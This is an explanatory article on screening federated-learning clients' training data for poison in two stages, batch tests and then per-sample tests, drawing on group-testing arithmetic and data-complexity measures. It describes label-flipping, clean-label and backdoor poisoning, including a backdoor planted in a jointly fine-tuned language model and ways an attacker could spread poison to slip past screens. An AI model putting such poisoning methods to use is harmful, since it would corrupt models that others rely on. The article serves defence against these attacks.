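# Staged screening of training data for poison before local training

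## What is screened, when, and against whom

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over, usually for privacy reasons. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to a central server, which merges them. Clients can be phones, hospitals or companies. Some of a client's data may be poison, meaning samples that someone altered or inserted to damage the model or to plant a chosen behaviour in it. The server cannot see these samples because nobody outside a client can look at its training data.

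A screen checks a client's data and removes suspected poison before the client trains. A staged screen works in two passes. It first tests whole batches of samples using little compute, then examines individual samples only in the batches that look suspect.

### One round of federated learning

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard form of federated learning. The server sets up a neural network and sends its parameters to the clients. In each round, it picks some of the available clients. Each chosen client starts from the current global parameters, trains on its own data in many small steps that each reduce the model's error on a handful of samples, and uploads the result. The server averages the uploads to produce the global model for the next round. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses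 a common variant that weights each client by the size of its dataset.

Tolpegin and colleagues ran 200 rounds with 50 clients, using five per round, and by default made 10% of the clients malicious. If the server picks the five at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one of the five malicious clients. Anything a malicious client contributes goes into the average that every client receives next.

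The screen should run on the client, after the data arrives and before the first training step. A client with a fixed dataset can run it once, before the first round. A client that keeps collecting data must also screen the new data, so the screen's speed starts to matter.

### Kinds of poison

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers and sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker changes. Its running example is street signs.

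Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to cause errors in general and make the model useless to its owners. An attacker might add enough poisoned samples to a sign classifier's training set that it reads ordinary stop signs as speed limits. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors only on particular inputs or classes, which makes it harder to notice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly but output "speed limit" when one carries a certain sticker.

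Label flipping is a method that can serve an indiscriminate or a targeted aim. The attacker changes the samples' labels but not the samples themselves, for instance by labelling every airplane photograph as a bird. Tolpegin and colleagues used it for a targeted attack, relabelling dogs as cats in a standard set of small colour images. With 40% of clients malicious, the model failed to recognise any of the dogs in the test set, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

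In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the inputs, usually too slightly for a person to see. In one version, the attacker adjusts the pixels in a correctly labelled image of a speed-limit sign until the network's internal representation of it is nearly the same as its representation of one particular stop sign. After training, the network tends to classify that stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A person checking the training labels would not detect the attack, because the labels are correct. Backdoors can also be clean-label.

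### Who put the poison there

Whether the client is a victim or the attacker matters a great deal. Three named cases recur below.

The *contaminated client* is honest, but a third party has tampered with its data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors as the usual ways poison gets in. The threat model in *SCR* (2026) fits this case well, although that work is not about federated learning. In it, a malicious contributor may alter images and, where the attack needs it, their labels, but does not control the model or the training. The defender can read all the data and run any test on it, but does not know whether there is any poison, how much, or what the trigger looks like. This is the most favorable setting for a screen, since the party that runs it wants it to work.

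Poison is *scattered* when many honest clients each hold a little of it. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for companies that jointly fine-tune a language model on text from their users. A malicious user writes conversations that several companies later collect, but never joins the training. In the paper's tests, the backdoor began to show when about 2% of each client's samples were poison, and it was pronounced at around 10%. Server rules that discount outlying updates did little in most of these tests, plausibly because every update carried the same backdoor and none stood out.

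Scattered poison is also hard to screen for, because each client has only a small part of the evidence. The same team ran GraCeFul, a detector designed for data gathered in one place, separately on ten clients. With one language model and one type of trigger, it found 48.8% of the poison. A client may also hold mostly poison, in which case a screen that treats the minority as suspicious flags the clean data instead. In a test where poison made up 70% of the data on six clients in ten, purely local detection caught 11% of the poison. When the clients exchanged summary statistics through the server, detection rose to 98.8%.

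The *malicious client* controls its own data and software. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) says such a client can either corrupt its local data and train on it normally, or skip training and write a harmful update directly. A data screen cannot catch the second attack, and it helps against the first only if the client runs it. Tolpegin and colleagues assume a weaker attacker who can edit the data on a device but not the training procedure, so a screen built into that procedure would still run. Wehbi and colleagues test their filter against malicious clients, and protect it by placing it in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor whose programs the device's owner should not be able to alter. Their result depends on that hardware as much as on the filter.

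### The staged screen and the problem it answers

The idea of screening training data is much older than federated learning. Cinà and colleagues reason that poison has to differ from the other training samples in some way, or it would have no effect on the model, and that a test can check for this difference. But a detector that examines every sample closely uses most of its computation on clean data, and in federated learning the clients' own machines have to do that computation.

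In *Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) write that existing methods are hard to use in real-time applications because they are tedious and computationally heavy. They propose a hierarchical screen that works on batches, with a detector trained in advance on measures of how hard a labelled dataset is to classify.

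A staged screen finishes before local training starts. The client divides its data into batches, and the batch stage passes or flags each batch as a whole. Samples in passed batches go straight into the training data. The sample stage then checks each sample in the flagged batches. The client discards or sets aside the samples that fail and returns the rest to the training data.

Staged screening saves work only on batches that pass the first test, because they skip the second. If poison is rare or concentrated in a few batches, many batches can skip it. If a little poison has spread into nearly every batch, a sensitive batch test flags nearly all of them, and the client has to run both stages on nearly all the data. An insensitive test can pass a poisoned batch, which then isn't checked again.

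The complaint about speed no longer holds for every method. Zhao and colleagues report that the main part of ProtegoFed's sample-by-sample filter took 12.43 seconds and the remaining steps less than half a second. The filter ran once, before 100 rounds of training. Total training time was shorter with the filter than without it, presumably because clients had fewer samples to train on. But these clients held little data. For three of the four datasets, the team spread 5,000 training samples over 25 clients, or 200 each in the even split. The case for a fast first stage is stronger where a client holds far more data or where new data arrives all the time.

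The studies also cover different kinds of poisoning. Wang and colleagues address indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins a model's usefulness, and describe their method as not specific to any attack or scenario. The experiments in *ProtegoFed* and *FL-PBM* are about backdoors. Without testing, we can't assume that a defense that works against one kind of poisoning also works against the other.

### Why screen before training

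Many poison detectors need a model that has already learned from the suspect data. As *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the method, the defender trains a network from scratch on the entire poisoned dataset, finds the samples that left distinctive traces in the network, and removes them. The defender then has to train again on the remaining data. *A Chaos Driven Metric for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2025) objects to the amount of computation this takes, and the objection is stronger when every client must complete the whole process before contributing anything.

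People accept the drawbacks of training before screening because training makes poison easier to detect. Networks often learn a backdoor faster than the real task because the trigger always leads to the same answer. ABL, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) covers among training-time defences, uses this difference in speed to pick out samples whose error drops suspiciously early, and later makes the model unlearn them. *Secure Transfer Learning* reports a clear boundary between clean and poisoned samples after fine-tuning a whole network on poisoned data, though the boundary blurred when only the last part of the network was trainable. The main argument against screening before training is that this evidence isn't available yet.

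A small client may have too little data for screening to detect poison. CUBE, a detector for text, must train an auxiliary model on the local data before it can judge any sample. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their 25 evenly matched clients, it caught none of the poison in any of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. They attribute this partly to the auxiliary model having too little data to learn from.

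"Before training" covers several arrangements, which differ in how much computation they need. Wehbi and colleagues use no trained network in their filter, which compresses the images of each class to a few dimensions and looks for a separate cluster. ProtegoFed uses the global model that the server has just sent and computes the change each sample would make to it, without applying that change. Wang and colleagues train a detector ahead of time. None of these methods requires the client to first fit a model to its own suspect data.

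A second argument for acting early, from Wehbi and colleagues, is that defences during or after training leave the global model exposed from the first rounds. In one of their runs on German traffic signs with no defence, attack success passed 90% within 20 rounds. But Tolpegin and colleagues found that, at least for label flipping, the global model can still converge to good accuracy if the poisoning stops early enough. Since late action can sometimes undo early damage, the argument from cost seems stronger.

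### How to judge a screen

Four quantities matter, and a screen can do well on some of them while it fails on another.

*Poison caught* is the sensitivity of the screen, the share of poisoned samples that it flags. Many papers call this recall.

Measuring *clean data lost* takes two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the screen flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Many papers give only an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so the reader has to work out the two numbers. In one *ProtegoFed* test with 5,000 samples, a tenth of them poisoned, sensitivity was 99.6% and F1 was 76.7%. If those figures pool all the clients, precision was about 62%. The filter would then have flagged roughly 800 samples, including 300 clean ones, or 6.7% of the clean data. The model's accuracy was 68.7%, against 68.1%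 with no defence, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

*Computation spent* includes both stages of the screen, any model it must train, and any communication it requires between the clients and the server. A fair comparison also requires stating how many samples each client held.

*The model trained afterwards* is the last thing to measure, by its accuracy on clean inputs and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. For label flipping, recall on the attacked class replaces the attack success rate. Sensitivity is a poor substitute for these measurements because the attack depends on the poison that remains, and how little is enough varies between datasets. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GraCeFul caught 83.8% of one kind of poison in CoQA, a question-answering dataset, yet the attack success rate was still 93.8%. In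 another dataset, NQ, it caught slightly less of the same kind, 82.4%, and the attack success rate fell to 10.4%.

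## Grouping the data and choosing the batch size

A staged screen saves work only if the batch tests take less work than the sample tests they make unnecessary. That depends on how rare the poison is, how large the batches are, how much work each test takes, and which samples are grouped together. The basic arithmetic comes from blood testing in the Second World War.

### Dorfman's two rounds

In the early 1940s the United States tested military draftees for syphilis by analysing each man's blood separately. Most results were negative. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed pooling blood from several men and analysing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, the laboratory analyses each man's blood separately. The American Red Cross has screened donated blood for HIV and hepatitis this way, according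 to *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016).

The same two rounds work for training data. Let p be the poisoning rate, b the batch size, c_B the cost of one batch test and c_S the cost of one sample test. Suppose for now that the tests never err, and that each sample is poison with probability p regardless of its neighbours. A sample is clean with probability 1 − p, so a whole batch is clean with probability (1 − p)^b. The client pays c_B for every batch. With probability 1 − (1 − p)^b the batch contains poison, and the client then pays for b sample tests as well. Dividing the expected total by b gives the expected cost per sample:

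c_B/b + [1 − (1 − p)^b] c_S

The term c_B/b is each sample's share of the batch test, and it falls as b grows. The part in square brackets is the fraction of batches that go on to the sample stage. It rises with b, because one poisoned sample is enough to send the whole batch there.

Suppose a client has 10,000 samples, 1% of them poisoned, and a batch test takes as much compute as a sample test. Checking every sample alone takes 10,000 tests. With batches of 10, the client runs 1,000 batch tests, flags about 96 batches and runs 956 sample tests, or about 0.196 tests per sample overall. Batches of 20 halve the number of batch tests, but the client flags about 91 of the 500 batches and needs 1,821 sample tests, which raises the total to 0.232 tests per sample. The optimal batch size is 11, but its advantage over 10 is negligible.

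When pb is small, the bracket is close to pb, and the batch size that minimizes the work is about the square root of c_B/(p c_S). In the example that is √100, or 10. Because of the square root, if poison is a hundred times rarer, the best batch is only ten times larger. The best batch is smaller when a batch test takes less work. If a batch test took a tenth of the work of a sample test whatever the batch size, the best batch would hold three samples, and the average work per sample would drop to 0.063 of a sample test.

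Higher poisoning rates also call for smaller batches, and the saving shrinks. In Dorfman's table, the best batch size at a 2% rate is 8, which takes 27% as many tests as testing every sample individually. At 5% the best size is 5, with 43% as many tests; at 10% it is 4, with 59%; and at 30% it is 3, with 99%. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, show that above a rate of about 30.7%, no batch size beats individual testing, as long as testing a batch takes the same work as testing one sample.

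The backdoor in *ProtegoFed* succeeded at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. Screening in two stages would still save some work at those rates, but much less near 10%. For a client whose data is 70% poison, the batch stage would be wasted work.

### Choosing a size without knowing the rate

A client doesn't know its poisoning rate before it screens. If it picks batches of 10 because it expects 1% and the true rate is 10%, it runs 0.75 tests per sample, when batches of 4 would have needed 0.59. At 30% it runs 1.07, more than if it had tested every sample individually. Smaller batches reduce the number of tests when poisoning is heavier than expected, but they add tests for clients with no poison, and many clients will have none. Those clients run only the batch stage, which takes 0.10 tests per sample with batches of 10 and 0.25 with batches of 4.

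A client can estimate the poisoning rate from its first batches, which can help it choose the batch size. If it groups samples at random into batches of b and flags a share f of them, the poisoning rate is roughly 1 − (1 − f)^(1/b). Flagging 18 of the first 100 batches of 20 would suggest a rate of about 1%. If the client flags nearly all of the first batches, it should switch to testing samples one at a time. Aldridge and colleagues describe a similar use of pooled tests in biology, where researchers estimate what proportion of insects carry a disease without identifying the carriers.

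### When larger batches cost more to test

Dorfman set two conditions for a saving. The defect must be rare, and testing a group must be easier than testing its members separately. Blood testing meets the second condition well because one analysis costs the same for a pool of five as for a pool of ten, but data screening usually doesn't because a computer has to read every sample in the batch.

A more realistic batch cost is c_B = f + gb, where f is now a fixed cost per batch and g is the cost of processing one sample within it. The expected cost per sample becomes g + f/b + [1 − (1 − p)^b] c_S, which cannot fall below g for any batch size.

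Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, give figures that let us calculate f and g for a real network. They were searching for rare images rather than poison, and about 0.1% of the 48,800 photographs in their test set showed firearms. They adapted an image classifier to take a group of photographs at once and report whether any contained a firearm, and they tried three ways of pooling.

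The simplest method averaged the photographs' pixels and ran the network once on the blended picture. It found 92% of the firearm images when it blended two photographs at a time, but only 64% when it blended four. Another method ran the network's early layers on each photograph separately, merged the resulting features by keeping the largest value at each position, and ran the remaining layers once for the whole group. The last method merged the photographs' features in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on at successive depths of the network. Both methods of merging features found every firearm image at every group size tested, up to 16.

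For the version that merges features once, the computation totals imply that processing a group of b photographs takes about 0.78 + 0.22b times the computation of running the full network on one photograph. Each photograph therefore adds about a fifth of a full run, however large the group.

The table shows the expected work per sample in the running example, measured in sample tests, for three assumptions about how much work a batch test takes. The poisoning rate is 1%. The last column is for a batch test with no fixed overhead, which takes a tenth of the work of a sample test for each sample it reads.

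| Batch size | Batches flagged | c_B = 1 | c_B = 0.78 + 0.22b | c_B = 0.1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

With the price from Liang and Zou, the best batch size hardly changes, but the cost at that size doubles. The poisoning rate at which the saving disappears also falls, from about 0.31 to about 0.22.

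In the last column, the computation needed only increases as batches grow. All the saving there comes from the lightweight first test, not from grouping. In that case, the client should use the smallest batches on which the test works. These may still contain a fair number of samples, since a property such as the overlap between two classes doesn't exist for a single sample. The case for small batches is even stronger when a test compares every pair of samples in a batch, because the computation per sample then grows with batch size.

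Large batches have another drawback when the test returns a score instead of a yes or no. Dorfman considered this case for chemical lots, where the impurity of a pool is the average impurity of the lots in it. To be sure of catching one bad lot among n, an inspector has to retest whenever the pool's impurity exceeds 1/n of the acceptable limit. For a pool of 20, that is a twentieth of the limit, and a pool of good lots may exceed it. If the inspector sets a higher threshold, some bad lots will get through.

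### Which samples go together

The formula applies when poison is scattered at random. Otherwise, the actual share of batches that contain poison has to replace the bracketed term, and this can change the cost more than any adjustment to b.

In the running example, 100 poisoned samples scattered at random land in about 91 of the 500 batches of 20. If they arrive together and the client forms batches in order of arrival, they land in only 5 batches, or 6 if the first one falls partway through a batch. This reduces the total from 2,321 tests to about 600. An attacker who put exactly one poisoned sample in each of 100 batches would force 2,500 tests, slightly more than random scattering does.

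Clustered poison also makes larger batches attractive. With batches of 100, the client could find a single run of 100 poisoned samples in 200 to 300 tests, but would need about 6,440 if the poison were scattered. Batches of 10 would need about 1,100 tests for clustered poison and 1,956 for scattered poison. Unless the client has good reason to expect clusters, the smaller size seems safer.

Aldridge and colleagues report that the University of Cambridge used this kind of clustering when it tested students for Covid-19, pooling them by social bubble, typically about eight people. Students who mix with one another are more likely to be infected together, so their infections fall into fewer pools.

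**Random grouping** doesn't require knowing where the data came from. An attacker can't predict which samples will share a batch, and each batch looks roughly like the whole dataset, so the batch test has a consistent baseline. But shuffling breaks up any clusters.

**Grouping by class**, meaning by each sample's label, helps when the attacker gives all the poison the same label, as in many backdoor attacks. Suppose the 10,000 samples fall into ten equal classes and all 100 poisoned samples have the same label. That class is then 10% poison and the others are clean. With batches of 20 formed within classes, about 44 batches would contain poison instead of 91, and screening would take about 1,380 tests in total. Grouping by class gains nothing if the attacker changes labels at random across all classes.

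Several detectors that examine individual samples work class by class. *SAGE* (2026) describes two of them among its baselines. Activation Clustering splits each class into two clusters, using the values in the network's final layer, and flags the smaller one. SPECTRE estimates what is typical for each class and removes the samples that deviate most. But a client that screens batches with complexity measures, as Wang and colleagues do, needs at least two classes in each batch, because a batch with only one label poses no classification problem.

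**Grouping by source** puts samples from the same device, user account or supplier together. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), did this for sensor networks, reasoning that an attacker can usually take over only some of the sensors. For each source, they trained one model with its data and one without, then compared the two on a small set of trusted samples. If the model did better without the source, they removed all of that source's data. This takes one test per source, whereas an earlier method, RONI, needs at least one training run per sample.

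On synthetic data with 10 points per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, the filter raised the final model's accuracy from 50.1% to 75.4%. A model trained only on the legitimate points reached 90.5%. But with 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the filter reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly removing a large group does a lot of damage. Their method has no second stage that could recover clean samples from a rejected group, and a staged screen would add one. The experiments also suited source grouping unusually well, because no device sent a mix of poisoned and clean data.

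Source labels also help when the client has no trusted samples. The client can split its data at random into a training half and an evaluation half, but a poisoned source will contribute to both. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from the training half moved the model's decision boundary close to the right place, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation half still contained poison. When they removed the source from both halves, measured accuracy rose to 93%, and the test correctly flagged the source as poisoned.

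All this depends on source labels that an attacker can't forge. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographic records for this purpose. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a standard for detecting tampering in media files to training datasets. Such records can show that nobody has changed the data since someone signed it, but not that it was clean when signed. That may be enough for grouping. In the *ProtegoFed* scenario, for example, grouping by a reliable account name would put each company's share of the malicious user's conversations into a few batches.

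**Grouping by time** relies on attacks coming in bursts. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used it to clean training data for systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything else. The team cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. Each model then labelled every packet (a small unit of network data) in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal, and the team dropped packets that too many models labelled abnormal. An attack confined to a few slices could corrupt only a few models.

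With one of the two detectors the team tried, cleaning raised the detection rate for attacks in later traffic from zero to 100% on all three servers, while false alarms stayed at or below 0.34%. When the team placed one attack packet in every slice and in the data to be cleaned, the detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. This system used the slices to train the voting models and didn't flag or pass the slices, so the result doesn't measure a staged screen. It does show that grouping by time can fail badly when a patient attacker spreads the poison across the slices. The slices also had to be long enough to train a usable model. Any batch test that needs a minimum number of samples will have a similar limit.

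A client could also sort samples by how suspicious they look before forming batches. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) does something close to this for backdoors. It trains a network on the suspect data and ranks the samples by their remaining error, which tends to be lowest for poison. Some clean samples have equally low error, so no fixed cut-off separates them from the poison, but the low-error end of the ranking has a much higher proportion of poison than the whole dataset. However, the client must first train on the suspect data, which a screen before training is meant to avoid.

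### Splitting flagged batches

Dorfman's second round is wasteful when poison is rare. In the running example with batches of 10, about 96% of flagged batches contain exactly one poisoned sample, so nine of the ten sample tests in each of those batches are run on clean samples.

Aldridge and colleagues trace the idea of repeatedly splitting a positive group to Sobel and Groll's *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample*. The client tests half of a flagged batch. If that half contains poison, the client splits it again; if not, the poison must be in the other half, which the client can split without testing it first. The client continues until one sample remains. In a batch of 16 with one poisoned sample, this takes four tests instead of 16, plus a fifth to check that the other 15 samples are clean. If they aren't, the client repeats the process on them.

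Splitting makes much larger batches worthwhile. Suppose the client in the running example starts with 100 batches of 100. Finding a poisoned sample takes at most seven halving tests. Including the tests of whole batches and of what remains after each find, the client needs at most 900 tests, however the poison is distributed, compared with an average of 1,956 for the two-round scheme. Little further improvement is possible, because no scheme of error-free yes-or-no tests can guarantee to find 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 with fewer than about 803 tests. Splitting helps less at high poisoning rates. According to Aldridge and colleagues, testing each sample individually is the best strategy above a rate of about 0.382, even when each test can depend on earlier results.

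These figures assume that a test of 100 samples takes no more work than a test of one and is just as reliable. A wrong result early in the search can make the client search the clean half. The search's tests also have to run one after another, while all the sample tests in Dorfman's second round can run at the same time. Laboratories testing for Covid-19 mostly chose Dorfman's scheme, partly because each round was slow.

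Liang and Zou compared both approaches on their firearm images. With groups of 16 and the version that merges photographs in pairs, two rounds took 46.1% of the computation needed to test every photograph alone. Repeated splitting took 26.4%, the best result in the study. For two rounds, groups of 8 were better than groups of 16, taking 31.8%.

False alarms explain much of the difference. The test set contained about 49 firearm images, so an error-free test would have flagged at most 49 groups. The totals imply the network flagged 786 groups of 16, and in the two-round scheme each flagged group required 16 more runs of the full network. With splitting, a smaller group test could clear many of those photographs first. The additional tests also reduced the share of harmless photographs wrongly reported as firearms, from 0.18% with individual testing to 0.02%.

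A poison screen is unlikely to save as much. A firearm is visible in a single photograph, whereas flipping a label leaves the image itself unchanged. Liang and Zou also had labelled examples to train the network, while a client generally has no examples of the attack it faces. Finally, the firearm images were much rarer than the 1% in the running example.

Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, extended the method in two ways. First, their network estimates how many objectionable images each pool contains, and it places every image in several pools while running the early layers on it only once. A separate algorithm then uses the counts to identify those images without further rounds, tolerating some errors in the counts. Second, they built a pooled search for off-topic images on a single-subject forum,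 where the objectionable images have no fixed class. That is closer to a client's position, although an off-topic image usually looks different from its neighbours, and attackers often design poison so that it doesn't.

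## Building the test for whole batches

Flipping labels usually puts some samples of one class among samples of another, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. The batch stage can use this effect without judging individual samples. The client computes a few numbers that describe how hard the batch is to classify, and a detector uses them to judge the batch as a whole. Wang and colleagues built their screen on this idea. The method works only if poison changes the numbers more than they vary between clean batches.

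### Measuring how hard a batch is to classify

Ho and Basu studied such numbers, known as complexity measures, in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems* (2002). They found that real classification problems have structure that randomly labelled points lack. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) surveys these and later measures, and rescales them so that a higher value always means a harder problem. The definitions below use the rescaled versions for a batch of n samples.

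*Fisher's discriminant ratio* looks at one feature at a time, a feature being one of the numbers that describe a sample. For two classes, its usual form is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), the squared distance between the class averages divided by the sum of the class variances. Lorena and colleagues use a close relative that also works for more than two classes:

r = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / ΣΣ(x − μ_c)²

Here n_c is the number of samples in class c, μ_c is their average, and μ is the average of the whole batch. The numerator sums over the classes, and the denominator sums over every sample x in every class. One good feature is enough to separate the classes, so the measure takes the largest r across all features and converts it to F1 = 1/(1 + r). This F1 is unrelated to the F1 score used to grade detectors.

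The *share of points on the class boundary*, N1, starts from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the samples. N1 is the number of samples linked to a sample from a different class, divided by n.

*Nearest-neighbour error*, N3, is the number of samples whose nearest neighbour has a different label, divided by n.

For *linear separability*, the client fits a straight boundary between two classes. L2 is the share of samples on the wrong side. L1 also reflects their distance from the boundary. It equals S/(1 + S), where S is the average distance across all samples, counting those on the correct side as zero.

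In an example batch of ten samples with a single feature, class A has the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and class B has 13, 15, 16, 18 and 19. An attacker flips the labels of the samples with values 4 and 16.

Before the attack, the class averages are 3.8 and 16.2, and the batch average is 10. The numerator of r is 5 × 6.2² + 5 × 6.2² = 384.4 and the denominator is 45.6, so r is 8.43 and F1 is 0.11. After the attack, the class averages are 6.2 and 13.8. The numerator falls to 144.4 and the denominator rises to 285.6, so r is 0.51 and F1 is 0.66.

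The other measures only require counting. With one feature, the spanning tree links each sample to the next one along the line. In the clean batch, only the link from 7 to 13 joins different classes, so two samples are on the boundary. After the flips, five links join different classes, so eight samples are on the boundary.

| Measure | Clean batch | Labels flipped at 4 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (overlap on the best feature) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
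| N1 (share of points on the boundary) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| N3 (nearest-neighbour error) | 0 | 0.40 |
| L2 (error of a straight boundary) | 0 | 0.20 |

The effect depends on which labels the attacker flips. Flipping the samples at 15 and 16 instead would raise N3 only to 0.10, because they are each other's nearest neighbours and their labels would still match. N1 would still rise to 0.50.

Each measure also fails on some kinds of data. If one class forms a ring around the other, F1 indicates a hard problem even though the classes don't overlap. N1 can be high even when a straight line separates the classes perfectly, if the gap between them is narrower than the usual distance between samples of the same class. A few outliers can raise L1.

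A detector should therefore combine several measures, preferably ones that don't duplicate each other. In *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, Ho (2003) computed 12 measures for 844 two-class problems from public datasets and 100 artificial problems with random labels. No single measure fully separated the linearly separable problems, the other real problems and the random ones. N1 and N3 had a correlation of 0.96, so a detector gains little from using both. Fisher's ratio had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any other measure. But these correlations come from differences between datasets, and poison could change the measures in a different pattern.

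### How far one poisoned sample moves the result

Detection looks easy in the toy batch because a fifth of its labels are wrong and its classes were already far apart. In the running example, where 1% of 10,000 samples are poison, about nine in ten of the poisoned batches of 20 contain only one poisoned sample. Clean batches also contain some samples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class.

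Suppose this happens to 10% of clean samples. On average, each sample is the nearest neighbour of one other, so a flipped label affects about two comparisons. Suppose each of those two has a 90% chance of being a mismatch after the flip, and that all mismatches are independent. If the client flags every batch of 20 with at least five mismatches, it flags 4% of clean batches and only 23% of batches with one flipped label. If it uses batches of 100 and flags those with at least 16 mismatches, it still flags 4% of clean batches, but only 10% of those with one flipped label.

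Large batches are better for detecting a high poisoning rate, and small ones are better for detecting a single poisoned sample. If the attacker flips 10% of the labels and the flips don't interfere with one another, the same thresholds catch about 69% of 20-sample batches with two flips and nearly all 100-sample batches with ten. Neither batch size is reliable at a 1% poisoning rate if nearest-neighbour error is the only measure and the classes overlap this much. Other measures would help to the extent that they add different information.

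The number of features also affects L2. With 19 or more features, a straight boundary can separate almost any batch of 20 samples, whatever their labels, so L2 could be zero in a batch full of flipped labels. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Ho warns that L2 can badly underestimate the true error when the training set is small. A client with images or text would first have to reduce each sample to a few informative features, for example with a network that someone else has already trained.

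Having many classes causes a similar problem. Lorena and colleagues apply the linear measures to each pair of classes and average the results. If ten classes share a batch of 20, each pair has about four samples, which is too few to learn much about the boundary between them. The client could put fewer classes in each batch or use larger batches.

### Why measuring once per sample is slow

Complexity measures can also help find individual flipped labels. For each training sample, an earlier sanitization method removes the sample and its nearest neighbours, measures the complexity of the remaining data, and restores the removed samples. It then uses the complexity values to separate poisoned from clean data.

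In the toy batch after the flips at 4 and 16, N3 is 0.40. Removing the flipped sample at 4 and its nearest neighbour, at 5, lowers N3 to 0.25. Removing the clean samples at 1 and 2 raises it to 0.50. But starting from the clean sample at 5 removes the same pair, so with only one neighbour removed, 4 and 5 get the same score and the method can't identify which of them is poison.

For n samples with m features, F1 takes roughly m × n operations, according to Lorena and colleagues. N1 and N3 take roughly m × n², because they need the distance between every pair of samples. A client with 10,000 samples has about 50 million pairs, so recomputing every distance after each removal would require around 500 billion distance calculations.

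A program can avoid much of this by storing all the distances once, since removing samples doesn't change the distances between the rest. It then needs to update N3 only for samples that have lost their nearest neighbour. Storing 50 million distances takes about 200 megabytes at four bytes each, which is manageable on a server but a lot on a small device. L1 and L2 have no such simple shortcut, since each removal requires fitting the straight boundary again.

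Testing 500 separate batches of 20 requires computing only 95,000 distances, 190 per batch. But a sample's nearest neighbour within its batch is usually farther away than its nearest neighbour in the full dataset, so it is more likely to belong to another class. Ho found an extreme case in training sets of two or three points, where the nearest neighbour almost always had the wrong label even though a straight line separated the classes.

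In *Causative label flip attack detection with data complexity measures*, Chan, He and colleagues (2021) avoided the repetition by judging the dataset as a whole. They described each dataset by its complexity measures and trained a two-class detector to distinguish attacked datasets from untouched ones. They report that the measures separated the two clearly. Their system trains with a robust learning method if the detector finds an attack, and an ordinary one otherwise. A batch stage can use the same kind of detector on much smaller sets of data, and send a flagged batch to the sample stage instead of changing how the model trains.

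### Training the batch detector

Wang and colleagues propose a supervised detector, which learns from labelled examples. In their abstract, they describe generating training data, computing complexity features, training a detection model and using it in what they call batch hierarchical detection. They also mention retraining for new attacks. The abstract doesn't give accuracy figures or running times, or identify the datasets or attacks behind the results.

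*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) describes a related detector, Diva, in much more detail. They describe their work as the first to link complexity measures to poisoning, although Chan and colleagues had published their detector two years earlier. Diva evaluates whole datasets, but its method suggests how to build a detector for batches.

**Generating examples** starts with labelled data that the builder trusts. The builder cuts it into batches of the size that clients will use, then poisons copies of some batches. Wang and colleagues credit their generation method with improving accuracy. For Diva, Chang and colleagues used a fast label-flipping attack called Falfa at a full range of poisoning rates. They also flipped labels at random in other copies so the detector could learn to tell an attack from ordinary labelling mistakes. A detector for rare poison would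 need many examples of batches with only one poisoned sample.

**Computing features** turns each batch into one row of numbers. Diva's rows contain 22 normalized complexity measures and five standard deviations. For a batch detector, each row also needs a label that records whether the builder poisoned the batch. The builder should group examples the way the clients will, because batches sorted by source or time may differ in complexity from random ones even when clean.

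The builder then trains the detector as an ordinary classifier that labels each batch clean or poisoned. The builder can do this once on a powerful computer and send the finished detector to every client. The builder must also choose how suspicious a batch has to look before the client flags it.

**Applying the detector** only requires the client to compute the same measures for each of its batches and run the detector on them. In a hierarchical scheme, the client could split a flagged batch and test the parts, much like the halving search in the previous section. Because complexity measures don't work on very small batches, the client eventually has to switch to a detector for single samples.

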